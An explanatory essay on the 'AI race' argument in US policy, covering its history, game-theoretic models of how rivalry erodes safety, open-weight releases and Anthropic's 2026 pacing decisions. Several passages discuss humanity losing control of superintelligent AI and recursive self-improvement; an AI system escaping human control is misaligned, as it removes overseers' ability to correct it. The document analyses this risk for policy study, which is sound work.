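# The "AI race" argument: how competition with rivals is used to justify open models and government use of AI

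## What the race argument says and where it came from

The "AI race" argument is the claim that a government should adopt a policy, or drop a rule, because a rival state will otherwise take the lead in artificial intelligence. In American texts the rival is nearly always China. Executives, lobbyists and officials have used the argument to support military spending, limits on chip exports, the publication of AI models that anyone can download, and faster use of AI in public agencies. They have also used it against privacy law, antitrust enforcement and state regulation of AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes a typical short version from Senator Ted Cruz. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", not to saddle developers with "European style regulations".

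### The premises

Speakers rarely set out the whole argument. Written in full, it runs:

1. A rival is competing with us for the same prize.
2. The prize goes to whoever leads.
3. The proposed policy speeds us up or slows the rival down.
4. Our winning, and not the rival's, matters enough to justify what the policy costs.

Therefore we should adopt the policy.

The premises about the rival's aims, the prize and the policy's effects are claims of fact that evidence can support or undermine. The last premise is a value judgment about whose lead would be good for the world, and how much safety, privacy or public money that lead is worth. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, came close to stating this judgment when he ordered the military to build AI into a variety of systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment",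 where alignment means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Someone could agree with Hegseth about China and the technology but still reject that judgment.

The race argument depends heavily on what the winner would gain. In the most ambitious version, the prize is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides this version into four theses: that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to get it first, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying remains its best option even after rivals react. He complains that people usually debate only the fourth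 and leave the others in the background. The short version of the argument makes it easy to overlook rivals' reactions, but a policy that speeds up one country may also speed up the other, in which case it produces no lead.

In the modest version of the argument, the winner gains a larger share of markets and some military advantage, so second place is also worth a good deal. Arbel and Tokson argue that such a lead would be worth having for the United States, but is no reason to skip weighing costs and benefits as is done for other technologies.

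They also doubt that an AI lead lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of the same kind. In some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest chips, the leader has stayed ahead for decades, but there the know-how is held in factories and by experienced staff. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, left the question open for military AI. He argued that first movers gain little if armed forces can easily adapt commercial systems, because the advantage then spreads fast, and that they gain more if adaptation is hard.

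The best reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and a small head start compounds. Even critics of the race disagree about whether the prize would go to the leader. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let followers catch up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take recursive self-improvement more seriously and think its early stages are arguably visible in the work that AI coding agents now do for AI developers.

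### The policies without the rival

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Strictly, an open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, but people often use the term for any open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The developer can change or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall open weights that others have already copied.

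The usual case for open models does not depend on competition with a rival. Researchers can examine an open model, and a hospital or small firm can run it on its own machines without depending on one supplier. Adding competition with China makes the case less secure, because it gives a reason to withhold a model's weights as well as a reason to publish them. If other countries build on an American open model, that counts as a gain in the race, but Chinese developers can build on it too. DeepSeek did so when it based some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

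Public-sector deployment is the use of AI systems by government bodies, civilian or military. Here too, the ordinary reasons are cheaper or better services. Competition with a rival mostly adds a reason to hurry, deploying this year and finishing the testing later. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or across countries. A country can lead in inventing a technology without leading in its diffusion.

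A leadership goal is an aim stated as a rank, such as "dominance", rather than as a result for citizens. Such a goal is hard to separate from competition, since a country can lead only if others rank below it. Yet most of the benefits people hope for from leading (growth, secure supplies, better medicine) can be stated as goals directly, and a country could achieve them from second place. It is also unclear what leading in AI as a whole would mean. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster gave the example of a Chinese company that builds the world's best language software for Chinese users but cannot necessarily sell the same service in other languages.

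For each of these policies, then, the useful question is what the rival adds to reasons that people already had.

### From China's 2017 plan to the American technology stack

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage", so Americans did not invent the competitive language. But the drafters also gave reasons unrelated to competition, such as an ageing population and more precise public services, and they made "open-source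 sharing" a basic principle.

The translators disagreed on the emphasis. In a brief written with colleagues, Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a wish list centred on China's domestic problems and said it would be wrong to see it merely as a ploy for world domination. Elsa Kania gave more weight to international competition and thought China might overtake the United States.

Washington paid most attention to the rank. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of a critical paper on the subject, describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS presented the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which became the most quoted line of the period. *AGI*, a set of conference slides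 by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), places the line beside the Chinese phrase about first-mover advantage.

Companies soon began citing competition with China to argue against domestic regulation, even on unrelated issues. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, Zuckerberg accepted special consent for face recognition but said American companies had to be free to innovate in that area "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes, which a photographer captured, also included a prepared reply to a question about breaking up Facebook, saying that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".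 The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, later cited that reply.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the argument official backing. Congress created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In 2021 its members warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt and a colleague continued to pursue its goals through a privately funded successor.

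Export controls shifted the argument from speeding up U.S. AI development to slowing down China's. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift because the controls directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Biden administration added restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

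OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first controls, and the race argument took on a larger goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got it first would stay ahead. Mateusz dates the prominence of this version to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published widely read essays. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence for their claims that the Chinese government intended to do the same.

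DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that the president had been right to rescind the order. Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made, and R1 can hardly have caused it, since the model came out the same day.

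Several people around Trump doubted that AGI was close. If the race is not to reach AGI, restricting China's access to chips loses much of its point. Sacks redefined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models that other countries might buy. This race for diffusion was a theme of the White House's AI Action Plan by July 2025. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from guarding the American advantage in chips to exploiting it abroad. Some supporters of the race also criticised the older policy. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls push countries away from American suppliers, which China is ready to replace.

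People have used the goal of beating China to argue both for withholding American hardware and for selling it. Those who agree that there is a race can still disagree about policy, because they differ on what the prize is and which measures would win it. The wording of the argument has changed less than the policies it is used to support. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg in August 2026 on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump a month later saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

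### Talk of a race and an actual race

In an early paper on the subject, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the rhetoric of a race from a real competition to develop AI for superiority. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its goals. They warned that a real race gives developers reason to cut corners on safety and may push states towards conflict, and that the rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing. Hagendorff (2019) draws on their paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and describes one such harm: people who see a fierce competition come to treat ethical considerations as impediments and stop seeing research as a shared project.

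Talk of a race may also create one. Each country's spending looks hostile to the other, which responds by spending more. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma, and Arbel and Tokson think race talk contributes to it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. Transformer relays one anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening words about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

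Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that the US-China race for global dominance is in important respects a fiction, because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". Whether he is right depends on what China is trying to do, and settling that requires evidence from China.

Even if both sides are clearly racing, it may be a mistake for either to win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

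### What would show influence

Whether the argument changes decisions is a separate question from whether it is sound, and counting how often people invoke China will not answer it. To credit the argument with a policy, one would want evidence that someone presented it to the decision-makers, that they repeated it, that they then changed their decision, and that other explanations for the change fail.

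*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses first linked unfettered AI development to the protection of American values, and that a number of senators then adopted the idea. This order suggests that the senators got the idea from the witnesses at these hearings, but does not show it, since Zuckerberg had told the Senate much the same thing in 2018.

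Decisions changed by the race argument are harder to find than insiders suggest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Antitrust is a counterexample. Facebook's leaders had been warning since 2018 that breaking up American companies would help Chinese ones. In July 2021 Biden rejected that reasoning in an order on competition, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

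The hardest part is ruling out other explanations. Officials may favour a policy because they fear China's military, without any company persuading them. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the literature on the related idea of an AI cold war and found that its main driver was security thinking among officials and policy commentators. The 2022 chip controls show how hard it is to separate security fears from company influence. Reporters at WIRED traced the key work to a few officials with backgrounds in research and security policy, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. That looks more like conviction than lobbying, but Matheny had also worked at Schmidt's commission, which included many people from the industry.

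## Theory: what rivalry does to safety and to openness

Competition gives AI developers a reason to cut corners on safety. The strength of that reason depends on the number of competitors, how much safety work slows development, and how bad each competitor thinks losing would be. Game theorists have built small models of how these factors interact. The models contain no data about the United States or China, and nobody can measure most of the quantities in them. They are useful because they show what someone has to assume to conclude that racing is dangerous, or that it is not.

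### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

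A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters compared with caution depends on μ. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, but when μ is small, skimping can decide the race.

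In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all n teams face the same problem, they settle on the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team raises its safety by a tiny amount ε.

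- It gains when it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, because a disaster is then less likely by ε. The gain is ε/n.
- It loses some chance of winning, namely ε/μ. Each lost victory goes to a rival with the same safety level s, so the team gets s(1 − e) where it would have had s, a difference of es. The loss is ε·es/μ.

At equilibrium no team can do better by changing its choice alone, so the gain and the loss must be equal:

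1/n = es/μ, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least ne. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula by considering a small cut in safety instead of a small rise.

When μ = 1, two teams with enmity of 0.5 choose s = 1, so there is no risk of disaster, but they are at the threshold, and a third team would raise the risk to 33%. Two teams with enmity of 1 choose s = 0.5, so the risk is 50%. With five teams at the same enmity, it is 80%. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while it still gains the same speed by skimping on safety.

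Hostile rhetoric enters the model as a higher e. If a politician persuades developers that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, and e rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk in the two-team example rises from zero to 50 percent, even with the same technology and number of competitors. The model does not address whether speeches change how developers or governments feel about losing. Armstrong and colleagues also did not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, an attitude that puts e above 1. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red", taken literally, expresses that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" over AI.

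These results depend on safety slowing teams down. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by half a unit, the equilibrium safety level would double, and two teams at full enmity would choose complete safety. If it didn't lower the score, enmity would make no difference. Real precautions vary in how much they slow a developer. Months of testing before a release give competitors time to advance, whereas training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. One solution is therefore research into safety methods that slow developers less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest preferring technical approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking, encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

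Their least expected result is about information. The table applies their formulas to the case μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to hurry.

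### Luck and laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, which is again capability minus safety. The probability that the first state wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss whatever the states do. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 73% chance at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model turns into Armstrong's.

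More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting gives a larger advantage. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. Above that, it is more dangerous. Openness about capabilities can have either effect because states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or learn that they are close and cut safety drastically.

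Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had over a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. They chose this and their other historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. The episode is still a warning about the race argument, because an exaggerated account of a rival's progress was enough to produce a costly response.

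Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are bitter rivals or because losing would be very damaging whoever wins. They expect even enemies to cut few corners in a race to build a next-generation fighter jet, because second place is tolerable. The ambitious version of the race argument, in which the winner will dominate the world, therefore raises enmity just as calling the rival evil does. If the prize is only a larger market share, as in the modest version, enmity is lower and there is less reason to accept danger to win it.

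In the basic models only the winner can cause a disaster, but in AI the runners-up also release their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied an extension that seems closer to this situation, in which the loser's choices also affect the risk. Both sides became less careful at high enmity, because each side bears all the lost speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to use it safely. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and choose in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait. A close race is often the most dangerous, but if enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, the danger is greater while it is behind. That state cannot expect to win by waiting, so it risks deploying a technology it does not understand,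 and the leader may then hurry to finish first. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning is less of a worry because it holds back.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. An improvement from 18% to 16% would therefore lead the laggard to deploy, raising the overall risk. Larger improvements still help, and where enmity is so high that both sides would deploy anyway, every improvement helps. Raising enmity either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

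The three models differ somewhat on who should know what and how close competitors should be, but they all give the same result for enmity, which is the quantity that race rhetoric is most likely to increase.

### What openness does to a lead

The models distinguish between knowing a rival's capability and having it. An open-weight release gives rivals the capability itself. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers, among other questions, how such a release affects a race. Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but that its long-term effect would depend on what developers were open about. Openness about safety measures and a developer's goals looked beneficial, but openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. That would make it more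 likely that nobody could win while using a safety method that causes delay.

A developer that is six months ahead of its competitors can spend three months on testing and still be first. If publication lets them get within one month, the same three months of testing would let them overtake it. A developer that intends to win will then drop any precaution that takes longer than a month, however good it is.

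In Armstrong's terms, publishing a strong model probably increases n, because more teams can compete, and reduces μ, because they start from a similar level. Both changes lower safety. Stafford and colleagues similarly argue that when states cannot keep secrets, hopeless laggards become capable ones, and capable laggards are the kind that gamble.

But openness could also reduce enmity, e. Losing a race matters less if the winner lets everyone use the result, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. *The IAEA Solution*, another paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

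An open-weight release differs from that bargain because the developer gives the model to everyone and gets no promise in return. And when the stated purpose of publishing is to beat China, it is hard to see how publication would reassure anyone there. Releasing open models for the sake of the race may thus shrink the lead without bringing the main safety benefit of openness, which is lower enmity.

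A separate objection is that nobody can recall released weights. If an open-weight model turns out to help people attack computer systems, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it and modify it to remove safeguards. Stafford and colleagues note that someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon, without needing the materials and factory required to build a physical weapon from a stolen design. Model weights are more like the code, although running a large model requires expensive hardware.

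The strength of this objection depends on what is already public. If an equally capable Chinese model is available for download, withholding an American one prevents little misuse. Defenders of open release can fairly make this point, but only about models no more capable than those already available. It does not justify publishing a model that is well ahead of them, where a mistake would be most serious. And if each country publishes because the other is about to, freely available models become more capable with every round.

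### The case against racing

Other critics accept that national security matters but deny that dropping safety rules improves it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri says this belief rests on three false promises.

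The first claim is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, citing Stanford AI Index figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads in test scores were short-lived at the time, but it does not settle whether a lead would last if AI systems began to speed up their own development.

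The second promise is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and can push companies towards better products, as he thinks environmental standards did for the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The evidence here is weaker. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which suggests that regulation need not do serious harm but does not show that it helps.

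This point is also in tension with the game-theoretic models. A race creates a reason to drop safety rules only if those rules slow development, and in that case agreements between rivals become much more important. Governments that drop rules that don't slow development are making a mistake. A critic can argue that some rules slow development more than others, but must then identify which ones.

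The third promise is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri tests it over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He expects AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons in the medium term, and AI systems that people cannot control in the long term. In each case, he argues, abandoning oversight gives adversaries more opportunities. The title's allusion to nuclear deterrence fits in that each country's attempt to get ahead makes both more vulnerable. But this competition makes them careless, without the caution that deterrence is supposed to produce.

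Rendall and colleagues focus on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and describe three dangers: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the technology, no matter who builds it first.

War is a danger partly because governments can photograph missiles but cannot easily tell how good another country's AI is or what it would do in a conflict, so both sides might expect to win. A race could also encourage them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and might make one side fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about whether this fear would lead to a preventive attack, because the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. Their dismissal would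 make war less likely but leave governments less prepared for the third danger.

Their argument about losing control is close to Armstrong's, with some additions. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, takes people away from it, and makes both cooperation and public debate harder because everyone becomes more secretive. Disagreement about risk adds to the problem, because the developer most optimistic about a system's safety will deploy first, even if most of the others would have waited. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or will be easy to align will find loss of control less pressing, but the other two dangers would remain.

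Rendall and colleagues also see a way to cooperate without trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to give away what it learns about alignment. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bostrom likewise considers openness about safety beneficial. The finding that small safety improvements can backfire complicates the case for sharing, but it applies least to determined rivals who would deploy their systems regardless.

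### What if the rival is less careful?

The common reply to these critics is that restraint by one side gives the lead to someone worse. Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also wrote that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

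Armstrong's model allows a rough check on the reply, using a case that he and his colleagues did not work out. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would normally settle at s = 0.5, with a 50% risk of disaster. If one team commits to complete safety and the other carries on as before, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the risk falls slightly, to 44%. But if the other team sees the commitment and responds in its own interest, it raises its safety level to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut so many corners to win. The risk then drops to 12%, and the careful team's own chance of winning safely rises from the original 25% to 33%.

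The result is very different if the rival does not care about disaster and takes no precautions. A team that insists on complete safety then never wins, and disaster is certain. The careful team does best by lowering its safety level to one third, which still leaves a 93% risk of disaster. These figures assume that complete safety sets a team back by as much as the full gap between the least and most capable teams, and a team with a large advantage in skill would do better. Even so, they suggest that the reply works only if the rival is indifferent to disaster, not merely competitive or hostile. Against such a rival, changing its behaviour would help far more than outrunning it.

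People who make the reply often assume that an authoritarian government would be less careful about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues explore this assumption by supposing that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. In that case, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so its behavior becomes more like the autocracy's.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

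A more constructive reply is that a country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra work on alignment at the critical moment. The models give him some support. In Armstrong's public-information version, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead makes the winner safer.

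Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on several assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accept an American safety regime or be disarmed with tolerable losses. The US government would also have to want to spend its lead on safety, but the Trump administration has so far shown little interest in alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator at home. And a country that gets ahead by skimping on safety has more safety problems to fix in the time it gains, and may gain no time at all if its rival speeds up in response.

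Anthropic gave up some of its lead to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects including alignment.

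This is evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety in the middle of a race, without a law or an accident to force it. But six weeks is far less than the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks necessary. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

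Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft of the weights even if the rest of the industry did not slow down, and it is too early to know what Anthropic will achieve with the time. But Aschenbrenner's argument is about having enough time to solve alignment, and if Lifland is right that this takes many years, six weeks is a very small part of the time needed.

Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers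 can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei's figures suggest that the pressure on American companies not to delay comes mostly from each other. He said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between about 12% and 23% of that lead over China, but it could be half of a three-month lead over another American company. If China were the only competitor, the American companies could delay for several months and still be ahead. Congress could deal with the pressure between them, without China's agreement, by imposing the same delay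 on all of them. Amodei wants something similar, and the principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* include testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project disagree about what should come next, partly over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government is determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

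## How United States documents use the rival

Amodei and Lifland argue about how much to slow down, but official American policy is to stay ahead. The government documents behind that policy, and the letters companies wrote to influence it, mix reasons that depend on a rival with reasons that do not. One way to separate them is to delete China and every other adversary from a text and check which proposals still have a reason. Most of the proposals for open models and civilian agencies still have one, though they lose some urgency, while export restrictions have none.

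### Dominance as a standard for other rules

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It commits the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order sets a goal of leadership but names no rival. It also doesn't define dominance or set a measure of it, so readers can't tell from the text when the United States would have enough.

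The goal still had practical consequences. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety. He now told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and identify actions that conflicted with the dominance policy or hindered it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for other agencies, had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

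A rule could therefore fail the review for slowing the United States down, without anyone weighing what it achieved. An official who supported the rule could try to defend it as good for human flourishing, one of the order's stated purposes. But in the order's wording, flourishing is a result of dominance, not a separate standard that could outweigh it.

### Where China appears in the Action Plan

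Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy. The result was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also handling national security affairs. The plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

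No evidence is offered for the premise that the prize goes to the leader. The space race is also an awkward comparison, because the United States will always have been first to land people on the Moon, while another country could build a larger AI ecosystem next year.

The policy text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is about a race, but it mentions China in only three places. It calls for the government to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, contrasts China's fast-growing electricity grid with stagnant American capacity, and calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere it refers to "competitors", "adversaries" and "rivals".

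CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, points out that the plan consists of proposals. Trump put some into effect the same day with three executive orders on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None of the orders was specifically about open models.

### Open models and "geostrategic value"

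The plan's passage on open models starts with the usual arguments, which don't depend on competition with a rival. It says open models let start-ups avoid relying on one supplier, let businesses and governments keep sensitive data in-house, and give researchers the weights they need for rigorous experiments.

America's AI Action Plan turns to competition only after its other arguments for open models. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and says that open models could become world standards in academic research and some areas of business. "For that reason," it adds, "they also have geostrategic value." The plan does not explain what the United States would gain from a standard that anyone can use without its permission.

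The White House recommended five actions:

- Improve the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can rent it without signing long contracts.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme.
- Build a permanent organisation to run that programme.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
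- Bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

All five actions make sense even without competition from China. They also do little for the geostrategic aim, which depends on people in other countries choosing American models. None of them funds a leading open model or requires a company to release one. The document leaves the choice between open and closed "fundamentally up to the developer" and promises a supportive environment.

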